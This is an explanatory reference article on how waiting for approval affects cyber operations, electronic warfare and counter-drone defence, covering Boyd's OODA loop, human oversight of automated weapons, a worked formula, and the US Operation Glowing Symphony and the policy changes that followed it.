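# Approval delay in cyber operations, electronic warfare and drone combat

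## How waiting for approval can cost a force the initiative

Approval delay is the time a military force spends waiting for someone with authority to approve or reject an action. Every armed force accepts some delay because commanders, lawyers and ministers want to review certain actions first. The wait does most harm when the chance to act is short. Such chances are common in defence against drones and in cyber operations, which take place in and through computer networks. They are also common in electronic warfare, the use of radio and other electromagnetic energy to sense, deceive or disrupt an enemy, and protection against such use. An intruder's way into a network may close when the owner installs an update. Jamming sends radio noise or false signals so that a receiver cannot use its link or navigation signal, and it works against a drone only while the drone still needs that signal.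 A drone two kilometres from an airbase may leave the defenders little more than a minute to respond.

### Initiative, tempo and the decision window

Initiative is the ability to set the terms of a fight so that the opponent has to react. A force often gains it through tempo, the rate at which it decides and acts relative to its opponent. Even a slow force can have the higher tempo if its opponent is slower. *Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' 1997 manual on tactics, gives the Falklands war of 1982 as an example. British troops moved slowly over difficult ground in terrible weather, carrying much of their equipment on their backs, but they kept the initiative because the Argentine troops hardly moved once they had taken up their positions. A force also has to sustain its advantage in tempo, because if it outpaces its enemy only in bursts, it gives up the initiative whenever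 it stops to recover.

A decision window is the period in which an action would still have its intended effect. For example, according to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), once an enemy has detected a command post, the people in it have only a few minutes to move far enough to escape artillery fire. For the side with the artillery, those few minutes are the decision window. The 2022 edition was the Army's main manual on operations until a new one came out in March 2025 (Maxwell, *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, 2025).

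Decision latency is the time from noticing that action may be needed to the order to act, and approval delay is the part of it spent waiting for permission. Suppose a gun crew needs three minutes to confirm a target and then waits ten for permission to fire. Its decision latency is thirteen minutes, ten of them approval delay, and the target has moved by the time the shells land.

If an enemy command post moves while a force waits for approval to attack it, the post keeps issuing orders and the force has to search for it again. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, such a gap grows because the faster side is already on its second action while the slower side is still working out a response to the first, and by the fourth or fifth every response comes too late. The first advantage can be small. According to *ADP 3-13*, the U.S. Army's manual on information, small advantages help commanders gain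 and keep the initiative if they exploit them quickly.

### Boyd's loop and its critics

Much military writing about speed goes back to John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force fighter pilot who later studied why smaller forces sometimes beat larger ones. The Marine Corps introduces his ideas with air combat in the Korean War. The communist side's MiG-15 climbed and accelerated faster than the American F-86 and could sustain a tighter turn. Yet by the Marine Corps' figure, American pilots shot down about ten aircraft for each one they lost. The F-86's powered hydraulic controls let them switch manoeuvres more quickly, and its bubble canopy gave them a wider view. They drew the MiGs into a series of manoeuvres, gained a little time at each change, and used that time to get into a better position.

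Boyd generalised from cases like this. Each side observes itself, its surroundings and its enemy, orients by forming a mental picture of the situation, decides on a course of action, and acts. The action changes the situation, so observation begins again. Soldiers call this cycle the OODA loop, after the initials. In the popular version, the side that completes the loop more quickly wins. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) still describes military advantage as historically a matter of going through the four steps more skilfully and rapidly than the adversary. On that reading, an approval step is simply a loss, because it lengthens the loop by adding a delay between deciding and acting.

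Richards (2020) points out in *Boyd's OODA Loop* that Boyd never claimed a decisive advantage for the side with the quicker loop. Boyd used the term for about twenty years before he drew the loop in the 1990s, and his sketch looks little like a circle. Orientation is at its centre. Most actions follow directly from orientation, without an explicit decision, because people who share a picture of the situation already know what to do. A writer in Armed Forces Journal complained that the American military had let the loop shape its strategy and doctrine for two decades and had mostly used the wrong version.

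The main criticism of the popular version of Boyd's OODA loop is that acting faster on a wrong picture gains nothing. An article from INFORMS (2010), an operations research society, says Boyd knew this well. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, adds that emphasising rapid action can worsen the damage from faulty observation, and that a force may run through its own loop so fast that it loses track of what the opponent is doing. Daniels also doubts that a model of two pilots in a dogfight, with few inputs and one decision-maker on each side, applies to an organisation in which many people decide at different speeds.

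The Marine Corps chapter mostly praises speed, but it also warns against haste. It quotes General Patton, who said that troops who attack hastily, without reconnaissance or artillery support, get into action early but take a long time to finish. It also describes defenders who counterattack too soon and merely push back an enemy they could have cut off. In *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, Lieutenant-Colonel Alastair Luft of the Canadian forces (2023) argues that many battles would have ended differently if the fastest combatant always prevailed. According to a study of Boyd quoted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), relative tempo and changes of rhythm matter, but absolute speed does not.

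The British officer Jim Storr rejected the loop altogether, in a passage that Richards reproduces. Divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster than the loop would predict. A division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and apparently 24 to execute it, so its loop should last 36 hours or more. Storr's explanation was that forces observe, orient and act all the time, but make decisions only now and then.

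These objections apply to approval, because the approver sometimes knows something that the unit does not. For example, a friendly intelligence service may already have a source inside the target network, or the building next to the target may be a hospital. The wait then gives the force a better picture of the situation, which makes it part of what Boyd called orientation. If the approver only reads the same report more slowly, the force loses time and learns nothing new.

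### Where the time goes

Seven kinds of work lie between the first sign of a target and an effect on it:

- **Sensing:** a radar, a radio receiver or an analyst picks something up.
- **Identification:** in the definition of the U.S. Army's glossary of military terms, determining whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile.
- **Preparation:** finding a way into the network, tuning the jammer or aiming the gun.
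- **Deconfliction:** checking that the action will not harm friendly forces, intelligence sources or other operations.
- **Legal review:** checking the action against the law and the rules of engagement.
- **Approval:** waiting for someone with authority to say yes or no.
- **Execution:** carrying out the order.

Decision latency is the time from identification to approval. How much a force gains by cutting approval time depends on how long the other stages take. The figures in this table are invented, but the proportions are plausible for a planned intrusion into a well-defended network and for a drone flying toward a base.

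| Stage | Planned cyber operation | Drone approaching a base |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 2 days | 5 seconds |
| Identification | 5 days | 15 seconds |
| Preparation | 60 days | 5 seconds |
| Deconfliction | 7 days | 5 seconds |
| Legal review | 3 days | finished beforehand |
| Approval | 7 days | 60 seconds |
| Execution | 1 day | 10 seconds |
| Total | 85 days | 100 seconds |
| Total without approval | 78 days | 40 seconds |

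Approval takes up 8% of the time in the cyber operation. Without it, the operation would still take eleven weeks, so a headquarters would do better to look for a quicker way into the network. In the drone case, approval takes up 60% of the time. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in 72 seconds, and defenders who could otherwise respond with half a minute to spare are too late if they have to wait for approval.

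The right place to start is approval's share of the total delay, which people easily misjudge, though even a small saving can be decisive for a force that is only just too late. In the cyber column, deconfliction and legal review take ten days before anyone can sign the file. An approver who signs within the hour does not shorten those ten days, but a unit waiting for the answer may well blame the approver for all seventeen days.

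Stages can also overlap, as Storr's divisions showed. A headquarters that asks for permission on the first of its sixty days of preparation may have the answer long before it needs it, in which case approval adds no delay. Waiting for approval delays the operation when everything else is ready.

### Time scales in networks, on the radio and in the air

In an offensive cyber operation, getting into a defended network can take weeks or months, and an operator who hurries usually gives up some control over the effect or some of its force. The access may then last a long time, or an administrator may end it within an hour by changing a password. The U.S. Army tells its commanders that requests for effects in cyberspace run on a different timeline from their own operations, so they should ask early, during planning. They may also ask at short notice, but should not make the success of a mission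 depend on approval.

Network defence has to work much faster. Jan Kallberg of the Army Cyber Institute argued in C4ISRNET in 2020 that attacks at computational speed would leave no time for significant human deliberation before they had to be stopped. Any wait for a person's approval may therefore use up all the time a defender has to respond.

Jamming begins to work almost as soon as the transmitter is on. The delay comes from identifying which signal to attack and who else depends on the same frequency. Armies do part of this work before the enemy appears by listing frequencies to protect. The U.S. Army glossary defines "TABOO" frequencies as friendly frequencies so important that friendly forces must never deliberately jam them, including international distress channels. A crew may have a few seconds to act when a drone is on its final approach, or some minutes when a radio operator is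 about to change channel. A wholly new kind of enemy signal takes longer to jam because engineers first have to work out how to disrupt it.

People defending against small drones usually have between some tens of seconds and a few minutes to respond, depending on how far away they detect the drone and how fast it flies. Jacqueline Viteznik describes defensive systems that leave less time in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. The US Navy's Aegis system goes from detecting a threat to engaging it in seconds. Guns that protect bases against rockets and mortar shells fire within seconds of radar detection. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles against anti-tank weapons, defeat the incoming round in milliseconds. Nobody can approve individual shots that quickly, so the human decision is whether to switch the system on.

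### Who acts if nobody answers

Military writers distinguish between having a human in the loop and having a human on the loop. A system with a human in the loop cannot take an action until a person approves it. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person responds too slowly, the first system does nothing and the force may miss its chance to act, while the second goes ahead whether or not the action is right.

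In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli objects to the second arrangement because a machine that finishes an action before the supervisor could have intervened has, in practice, acted without authority. The commander is then responsible for the consequences of a decision they did not make. Oktenli adds that checking each step separately may not help either, since a series of harmless-looking steps (move here, scan that, open this) can add up to serious harm.

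Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe the same shift as a scale of five levels of autonomy. At the bottom, a machine sorts data and a person makes every decision. In the middle, the machine carries out limited tasks under a person's supervision. The danger there is that the supervisor drifts into passive monitoring, which Annett and Giordano consider insufficient. At the top, nobody with strategic oversight is present when the system acts. People instead exercise their authority beforehand, by designing the system and setting limits on its use.

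Approval can also become a formality, even with a human in the loop. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and experiments described later in this reference measure how it affects people who review machine decisions. Viteznik imagines a naval officer whose screen shows an approaching attack boat, a confidence score of 94% and a recommendation to engage. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask what accounts for the other 6%, and approves the strike.

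Viteznik proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming munitions. The evidence for five seconds is thin and comes largely from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot build even a minimal picture of the road, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Viteznik takes an upper bound of ten seconds from research in which late position updates made it harder to tell friend from enemy, but stale data is a different problem from too little time to think. The driving studies do support the weaker claim that an approval given in a second or two is probably worth very little.

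### Permission given beforehand

A force can also give approval in advance, when nobody is in a hurry, by permitting a lower commander or a machine to act within stated limits. This practice, called advance delegation, is old. The U.S. Marine Corps teaches commanders to state a mission and its purpose and leave the method to subordinates, who can then respond to a change on the spot "rather than running every decision through the higher commander for approval". Richards quotes Boyd as saying that, without a common outlook, superiors cannot give subordinates this freedom and still keep the whole operation coherent.

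The same idea appears in the U.S. Army glossary, which describes standing rules for the use of force as "preapproved directives". Immediate response authority lets a military commander inside the United States use the resources at hand to save lives or prevent great damage when civil authorities request help and there is no time to ask a higher authority. The definition excludes actions that would subject civilians to regulatory or compulsory military power.

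Delegation to machines raises harder questions, because a machine has no shared outlook to guide it when the rules do not fit. Kallberg still proposes it for network defence, by analogy with the early Cold War, when planners who were used to having days to react faced missiles that would arrive within minutes, and authorised responses in advance. Kallberg concedes that network defenders may face hundreds of possible scenarios and will choose among them based on beliefs about their own systems that may be wrong. Kallberg also concedes that attackers, who constantly probe networks, can gradually learn which actions trigger the automatic response and avoid them.

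Oktenli would make the permission a machine needs depend on the stakes. A machine might collect more sensor data or change its position without approval, since an error there does little harm and can be reversed. Before a strike near protected civilian infrastructure, it would have to wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. The check would be outside the AI system, so that an enemy who manipulated the system's inputs could not reach it. Oktenli argues that such a mechanism need not slow a force down and lets commanders use speed with confidence. That is persuasive for the low-stakes actions, but a machine that aborts a strike when nobody answers will miss some brief opportunities, and the commander has to accept that loss.

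### A worked example

The formula below is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. It weighs the cost of waiting against the cost of error. The value of acting after a review that lasts *t* minutes is

exp(−t/w) × [qV − (1 − q)L]

Here *w* is the mean length of the decision window in minutes. The first factor, exp(−t/w), is the chance that the window is still open when the review ends, assuming windows close at random. The action has a chance *q* of being right, with a gain of *V* if it is right and a loss of *L* if it is wrong. A force that misses the window does nothing, which counts as zero.

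Suppose the gain *V* is 1 and a ten-minute review raises *q* from 0.80 to 0.95. Suppose first that the window lasts 30 minutes on average and that an error causes a loss five times as large as the possible gain. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.80 − 0.20 × 5 = −0.20, so on average it does harm. After a review, the action has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70 if the window is still open. The chance of that is 0.72, so waiting for the review has an expected value of about 0.50, which is clearly better than acting at once.

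If the window averages 5 minutes and the harm from an error is no greater than the possible gain, acting at once is worth 0.60. The reviewed action would be worth 0.90 if it came in time, but the window is still open in only about 14% of cases, so its value falls to about 0.12. The table includes the two remaining combinations.

| Mean window | Loss from an error | Act at once | Review for 10 minutes |
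|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 5 minutes | 5 | −0.20 | 0.09 |

Acting without review is the better choice when windows are short and errors do little harm. When the loss from an error equals the gain from a success (*L* = 1), acting at once and waiting for review do equally well at a mean window of about 25 minutes. With a five-minute window, acting at once remains better until the loss from an error reaches about three and a half times the gain.

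The results depend heavily on how good the review is. Suppose automation bias leads reviewers to approve almost everything, so that review raises *q* only from 0.80 to 0.82. With a 30-minute window and errors that do little harm, waiting for review then yields 0.46, compared with 0.60 for acting at once, because the few errors it catches don't make up for the delay.

The formula also simplifies how real windows close. A drone's arrival time is fairly predictable, so a review does no harm until a certain second, after which it is too late to act. To choose *L*, someone also has to put a missed opportunity and a dead civilian on the same scale, and a commander can't get that judgment from a formula.

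In the last row, the most difficult case, acting at once does harm on average, and a review is worth hardly more than doing nothing because the window closes before the answer arrives in about 86% of cases. The realistic choice is between restraint and limits set in advance. Suppose planners can describe a class of targets for which immediate action is right 95 times in 100. Acting at once within that class is worth 0.70, even when errors do serious harm. If the unit holds its fire everywhere else, this approach does as well as a ten-minute review of every opening once the class contains about one opening in seven. But an enemy who learns the limits will try to make the wrong targets fit them, and if that pushes *q* below about 0.83, the delegated action does more harm than good.

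## US cyber operations before and after authority was delegated in 2018

In November 2016 the United States launched Operation Glowing Symphony, a cyber attack on the network that Islamic State used to publish propaganda. The Pentagon first had to seek the agreement of other departments, and a dispute with them went up to the cabinet. In 2018 President Trump gave the secretary of defense authority to approve many such operations without going back to the White House each time. The two periods can be compared to assess the harm approval delay does to cyber operations, but the evidence is uneven. The government has released internal reviews of the 2016 operation, while the evidence on later ones consists mostly of officials' remarks.

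The reviews come from U.S. Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations in cyberspace. The National Security Archive, a non-profit group at George Washington University, obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act and published them in *USCYBERCOM After Action Assessments Operation Glowing Symphony* (2020). Censors blacked out many passages, including the name of any agency that objected.

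### Operation Glowing Symphony

Cyber Command had attacked Islamic State's servers before, but the group's communications hubs reappeared almost as soon as they went down. According to WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019), which draws on interviews with participants, the new plan began with a Marine reservist named Neil. After months of tracing the group's videos and magazines to their source, Neil noticed that it managed its worldwide distribution through only ten core accounts and servers. Anyone who took over those ten could lock out the people who ran the rest.

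The military created a unit for the campaign, Joint Task Force ARES, in May 2016. Its operators got into the network partly by phishing (sending messages that trick the recipient into clicking on something harmful). They spent the spring and summer preparing the attack by collecting passwords and mapping the network from inside.

The ten nodes were on servers that also held the files of ordinary businesses. According to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*, the hosting sites were in 35 countries, many of them American allies. Defense Department officials and members of Congress wanted proof that the operators could delete Islamic State's files without affecting others on the same servers. The task force therefore spent months on small missions against the group's content on servers that also held something vital, such as hospital records. From these trials,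 the operators and their superiors learned that the method was precise enough to use outside Syria and Iraq.

On the night of the attack, four teams at Fort Meade in Maryland logged in as members of Islamic State, deleted files and changed passwords. At one point they had to answer a security question about the name of a pet, and 20 or 30 further targets depended on the answer. An analyst who had been watching the account's owner for a year knew that the man used "1-2-5-7" for everything, and called it out. The teams then worked through their list for another five or six hours.

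### The approval route in 2016

Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama issued in 2012, governed US cyber operations before authority was delegated in 2018. It was classified, but Edward Snowden's disclosures made the text public a year after it was issued. The directive reportedly required consensus among several departments, including Defense and State (Lin, 2022, *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*). Ryan Duff, a former operations planner at Cyber Command, told VICE that every operation Duff saw there went through an intense review by the entire government, and sometimes by foreign partners.

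U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation Glowing Symphony* lists the steps in the interagency review. Planners sent other agencies a concept of operations, which describes what a force intends to do and how. They presented it by video link to the State Department and the Pentagon's policy office. Task Force ARES then held a conference where participants developed targets, assigned forces and addressed some of the other agencies' concerns. A targeting board confirmed that Islamic State was a valid military target, and the package went to the Justice Department. At the end of the review, each agency could agree or file a formal objection, called a "non-concur".

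The commander of Cyber Command tried to settle objections with the leaders of the agencies concerned. Any that remained went to the secretary of defense, then to the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials meet, and its Principals Committee, where cabinet members meet.

Each mission also needed a "strike package" of four documents: an assessment of the intelligence and technical access that the United States could gain or lose, an assessment of the political and military consequences, a legal review, and the concept of operations. Separately, planners had to deconflict every target under a three-party agreement.

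*Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) arranges the released orders and briefings by date, which makes a rough timetable possible.

| Date | Step | Days since the task force's creation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2016 | Order creating Joint Task Force ARES | 0 |
| 12 September | Concept of operations | 130 |
| 7 October | Progress review | 155 |
| 4 November | Agreed plan for notifications | 183 |
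| 8 November | Authorisation | 187 |
| 9 November | Cyber Command's operation order | 188 |

If coordination with other agencies began with the September document, approval delay can account for at most 57 of the 187 days, or about 30%. The share is probably lower, because the planners were still submitting targets for deconfliction in early October and could not have attacked the next day even with permission. An earlier delay was longer. The military received an order to support the campaign against Islamic State in cyberspace in March 2015, and more than a year later, in April 2016, a briefing on the mission still contained only a very general concept.

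Cyber Command caused some of the coordination problems itself. In slides dated 22 November 2016, U.S. Cyber Command (2016) called its deconfliction processes "too immature". It recommended settling the requirements for a strike package before sending one to other agencies, and keeping an approved target list. The mission checklist also caused confusion because on 9 November the operations centre had moved on to version 14 while participants were still using version 13.

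CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* quotes a complaint from one briefing that target vetting was "lengthy and difficult". Cyber Command's remedy was to follow the existing vetting standards, under which all parties comment at the same time. Several agencies also struggled to finish their political-military assessments by the deadline. Moving the final decision to the Pentagon would not have sped up the vetting or the assessments, though a commander with delegated authority might have asked for fewer assessments.

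According to Defense News' *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020), Cyber Command had adopted a standard procedure for deconfliction by the time of the November slides, but an assessment after 120 days still found fault with the process. The slides also contain a proposal to pass targets of opportunity to allied forces and let them attack. This might have avoided the slow American procedure, but nobody had yet worked out whether an ally's checks would protect American agencies' operations, as that procedure was meant to do.

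### The objection and the cost of settling it

Volz (2020) reported in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* that at least one agency formally objected to the scope of the operation or the need for it. Cyber Command's commander could not resolve every concern and took the rest to the secretary of defense. This operation was the only time the government had used this procedure, and officials worked out much of it as they went along. After a series of committee meetings, the planners adjusted their concept, and the operation went ahead within the limits the committees had set.

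The censors removed the substance of the dispute, but former officials told Volz that the argument was about scope rather than simply whether to proceed. One of them described part of it as a classic debate of "collect vs destroy". An intelligence agency reading an enemy's email loses that source when somebody else locks the enemy out of the account.

Cabinet members also argued about whether to notify allies, particularly Germany, before attacking material on servers in their territory. SC Magazine's *Report Pentagon removed online ISIS propaganda in secret Operation Glowing Symphony* explains that not telling allies could harm later cooperation on cyber investigations, but telling more parties made a leak more likely. The agreed notification plan dates from four days before the authorisation, which suggests that this was one of the last questions the agencies settled.

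Cyber Command's 30-day assessment makes two statements about how the dispute affected the operation, and they are hard to reconcile. In an appendix, the command wrote that the time spent raising and negotiating objections had prevented it from doing something "as originally designed" (the verb is redacted). In the main text, it wrote that the agencies had resolved the objections in a way that respected their interests and still allowed the operation's timing and tempo to achieve the desired effect. Both statements can be true if the delay ruled out only one part of the plan. Volz could not determine how long the delay lasted or how much it mattered, and the 57 days in the timetable are only an upper limit on its length.

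The decision window stayed open during the wait, and the task force still took control of the ten nodes in November, after months inside the network. Review therefore led to some further weeks of propaganda and the loss of whatever the original design would have added. Under the formula in the previous section, a long window and a large possible loss from an error both favour review, and an error here could have damaged a hospital's records in a friendly country.

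### What the operation achieved

Cyber Command judged after 30 days, and again after 120, that it had "successfully contested" Islamic State in the information domain, according to The Washington Times (2020). Its detailed claims were more modest. In the 30-day assessment, it said the operation had used up Islamic State's time and resources, but described some of the visible effects as limited and temporary.

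Later accounts disagree about how long the damage lasted. Three people with access to internal reviews told WNYC that most of Islamic State's media servers were still down after six months. Its online magazine, *Dabiq*, missed deadlines and then folded, and its news agency's mobile app disappeared. But officials found that the group had restored the deleted material or moved it to other servers, according to *U.S. Cyberweapons, Used Against Iran and North Korea, Are a Disappointment*, a New York Times article archived by News Sniffer.

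Martelle cites outside evidence from Audrey Alexander, who tracked English-language extremist activity on Twitter from February 2016 to April 2017. Activity rose and fell in cycles until November 2016, then dropped markedly and did not recover. That timing is consistent with the operation having caused the drop. But there was also heavy fighting on the ground in those months, and the operation was timed to coincide with the offensive in Mosul, so a count of tweets cannot separate the effect of the operation from that of the fighting.

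In 2017 Ash Carter, who had been secretary of defense during the operations against Islamic State, criticized Cyber Command mainly for never really producing effective weapons or techniques against the group. He also wrote that when it did have something useful, the intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use.

If Islamic State could rebuild, one night's success was not enough, and approval delay mattered more in the months after the first strike than before it. A rebuilt account is a new target that may last only days. The first authorisation covered 30 days, and Cyber Command asked for a quicker way to settle objections so that it could pursue targets as they appeared. According to C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation*, the command wrote after 120 days that its ability to challenge the group would remain limited without significant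 policy changes from the secretary of defense's office. Yet in the 30-day assessment it had also advised using further operations to test the new procedures for objections before the government considered delegating more authority.

### What changed in 2018

Current and former officials told Volz that frustration over Glowing Symphony was one reason the Trump administration rewrote the rules. John Bolton, who became national security adviser in 2018, later described the process for getting departments to agree as "frozen solid". In August 2018 Trump rescinded Directive 20 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13).

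The memorandum is secret, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. Lin reports that a member of the Joint Staff said whoever received the authority could also make coordination decisions that would otherwise fall to the National Security Council. The Pentagon therefore gained a say in both whether to act and how to handle another department's objection. According to one newspaper account that Lin cites, the Pentagon could override the State Department without giving a reason and without the White House knowing.

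The 2018 memorandum delegated authority in advance to an official, within limits the president had set. The president kept some decisions, but the public does not know which. In CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*, Sean Plankey, who had worked on cyber policy in the Trump White House, called it a common mistake to think that the memorandum let the Pentagon act unilaterally.

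In the same year, Congress used the annual defence act to classify clandestine military operations in cyberspace as a "traditional military activity". US law exempts such activities from its rules on covert action, which require a written finding by the president. The act therefore removed a legal obstacle to approval below the president, and the memorandum determined who could give that approval.

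Officials reported that the new system was faster. Grant Schneider, the federal government's chief information security officer, called it "far more streamlined" and credited it with operational success, while saying it still allowed for deliberation between departments, according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*. C4ISRNET's article paraphrases a major general as saying that the process commanders now follow defaults toward action. The best-known operation under the new system is Cyber Command's disruption of internet access at a Russian "troll farm", an organisation that spreads disinformation, around the 2018 midterm elections. None of these accounts states how long approvals took before or after the change.

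Cyber operations were rare before 2018. According to SD Québec (2020), one official said he could count Cyber Command's operations over roughly a decade on "less than two fingers", and a member of Congress said the Pentagon had gone five years without an offensive one. Those counts must leave out a good deal, since the command was attacking Islamic State's servers even before Glowing Symphony. Michael Martelle of the National Security Archive told reporters that many of the command's procedures had existed only in theory until that campaign. By 2018 the command had experienced operators and a working deconfliction procedure as well as new authority, so the increase in activity does not show how much the authority contributed.

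### Revisions since 2022

In early 2022 the Biden administration began reviewing NSPM-13, CyberScoop reported at the time. The main dispute was over "third-party notification", or whether and how to tell a country before entering its networks to stop somebody else's operation. The Pentagon might, for example, want to disable a Russian server in a country that has no part in the conflict and may not know the server is there. The State Department wanted more influence over whether to warn such countries.

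A first agreement in May 2022 gave the State Department more ability to monitor and comment on these cases. The department pressed for more, but by November the Pentagon had kept the main parts of its 2018 authority, and a revised text was with President Biden for review. The table compares the three systems as officials and journalists have described them.

| | Directive of 2012 | Memorandum of 2018 | Revision of 2022 |
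|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a time-sensitive operation | Departments by consensus, with disputes going to White House committees | Secretary of defense, within set limits | Secretary of defense, within set limits |
| What happens if the State Department objects | Pentagon must reach agreement or take the dispute higher | Pentagon can override it without explanation | Pentagon must explain its reasons, and agencies can use a documented dispute process |
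| What the White House learns beforehand | Enough to take part in the decision | A briefing at the outset | Details of the plan well in advance |

In December 2025 four people familiar with the second Trump administration's plans told Nextgov/FCW that the administration would re-examine NSPM-13 as part of its new cyber strategy, though they warned that the plans might change (*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, 2025). One person spoke of wanting to "take off the kid gloves" at agencies that already had legal authority to hack. By early December 2026 the administration had announced no replacement for NSPM-13, and it was unclear whether it would loosen the limits further.

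### The dispute over interagency checks

Supporters of a wider review first point to harm that a military operator may be unable to see, such as the loss of another agency's source. Marks reports in *Here's the inside story of Cyber Command's campaign to hack ISIS* that Martelle also suspected, from a heavily censored passage, that another adversary, such as Russia or Iran, might have been inside Islamic State's networks during Glowing Symphony. That adversary could have watched American operators and copied their tools, and attacking more quickly would not have reduced that risk.

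Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told CyberScoop that many US allies feared an American operation in their networks could drag them into a confrontation. He placed the French near the top of the list. Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, warned in WNYC's report of an arms race, because each operation demonstrates methods that others can adopt. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, similarly argued that other countries can claim a right to do whatever the United States does. He proposed a sliding scale, with broader and more senior review for operations that carry more diplomatic risk, have more destructive effects or are more likely to set a precedent.

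Gary Corn, Cyber Command's former general counsel, defended delegation, saying that case-by-case decisions by the National Security Council would undermine it and that the Pentagon already reviews every proposed operation for compliance with the law. He did not categorically object to notifying third countries. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recalled that joint operations had suffered because the State Department took a long time to agree. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a source told CyberScoop that quick action by Cyber Command had helped to blunt Russian cyber operations. The source said these successes had strengthened the Pentagon's position in the review, but gave no example that an outsider could check.

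Putting one person in charge of the competing interests can also save time. The head of U.S. Cyber Command also runs the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and argued in 2026 that holding both posts makes it possible to decide "at the speed of war". That helps when the dispute is between those two organisations. But one person also held both posts in 2016, and some objections still had to go to the cabinet.

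Daniel and Corn disagree less than their positions suggest. A sliding scale leaves room for delegating low-risk operations, and Corn defended delegation only for certain operations. It is hard to decide beforehand which operations those should be. Lin would require the president's explicit approval for any operation that could reasonably affect an adversary's nuclear command and control, but not for every operation against satellites. Such a rule is harder to apply to Glowing Symphony. Deleting a propaganda video has a mild effect, and it caused a cabinet-level dispute only because of where the video was stored and who else might be reading the account.

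Secrecy makes it hard to refute either camp. Mark Montgomery, a former Senate staff member who helped write the 2018 legislation, said that nobody would know whether the Biden revision went too far until an operation ran into trouble. The loss of a source because of a hasty operation would be just as unlikely to become public.

### Was approval the bottleneck?

*Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is* (Neslony, 2026) describes an explanation for slow cyber operations that would hold even if approval were instant. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict, argues that a force can have any two of speed, control (hitting only the intended system) and intensity (the strength of the effect), but not all three. A force that rushes may hit the wrong system or cause unintended effects, while one that insists on control adds days or weeks of testing and approval. On this account, an operation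 with a powerful effect needs both careful planning and rapid execution, which the existing organisation cannot combine.

Glowing Symphony shows the same trade-off. The planners wanted a large effect in many countries and enough control to avoid damaging files stored alongside the targets, and achieving both took months of trials. Approval accounts for part of the time that control requires. A commander who skips approval saves that time, but still has to find a way in and test the method, or accept a greater chance of hitting the wrong target.

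Timothy Neslony, a retiring Air Force officer with more than 20 years in offensive cyber operations, accepts that this is how Cyber Command has worked but does not think it is inevitable. His argument opens on a Friday afternoon when an al-Qaeda-affiliated group had seized an American aid worker and was going to move her within the hour. Special operations forces needed her location in 30 minutes or less. For the cyber team, 30 minutes "might as well be 30 seconds". Neslony wants 30 minutes to become the standard because, he argues, a commander in a crisis will plan without cyber operators who cannot deliver in that time.

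Neslony attributes the delay to three causes, only one of which is approval. The first is the design of the force, which inherited the NSA's habits of patient intelligence work over months and years. The second is a shortage of experts. Cyber Command's operational arm has about 6,200 people in 135 teams, most of whom can use existing tools but cannot write or adapt them. When a tool does not match the target, the operation stalls until one of a few dozen "operator-developers" can help. The third is that senior officials far from the action must approve every significant step.

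Under the proposed remedies, experts would turn their techniques into reusable tools and into AI agents that do reconnaissance and choose tools (the next section describes Army Cyber Command's agents). New recruits would start in offence, move on to building tools and finish in defence, which Neslony considers the hardest job and which the military now gives to beginners. Approval would be modelled on the joint terminal attack controller, a specialist on the ground who can call in airstrikes under rules that higher commanders set beforehand. Cyber operators would receive similar authority in advance, in line with the regional commander's plan, but some operations would still go to higher headquarters for approval.

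The comparison with airstrikes is only partly apt. A controller can usually observe the target and knows roughly how far a bomb's blast will reach, but a cyber operator may see a server in a third country without knowing that an allied service is reading the same mailbox. Granting authority in advance would therefore require a target list that other agencies had already checked, so deconfliction would have to happen earlier. Cyber Command's experience in 2016 suggests that keeping such a list up to date takes considerable work.

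The 30-minute standard also suits some tasks much better than others. Finding a hostage means collecting information, and a mistake in collection need not damage anyone's system, although a raid on the wrong house would be serious. Neslony concedes that high-end attacks on well-defended targets, such as the sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, take months or years to develop. Even urgent operations rely on slow work done earlier, as with the analyst who needed a year to be able to answer "1-2-5-7" in a few seconds.

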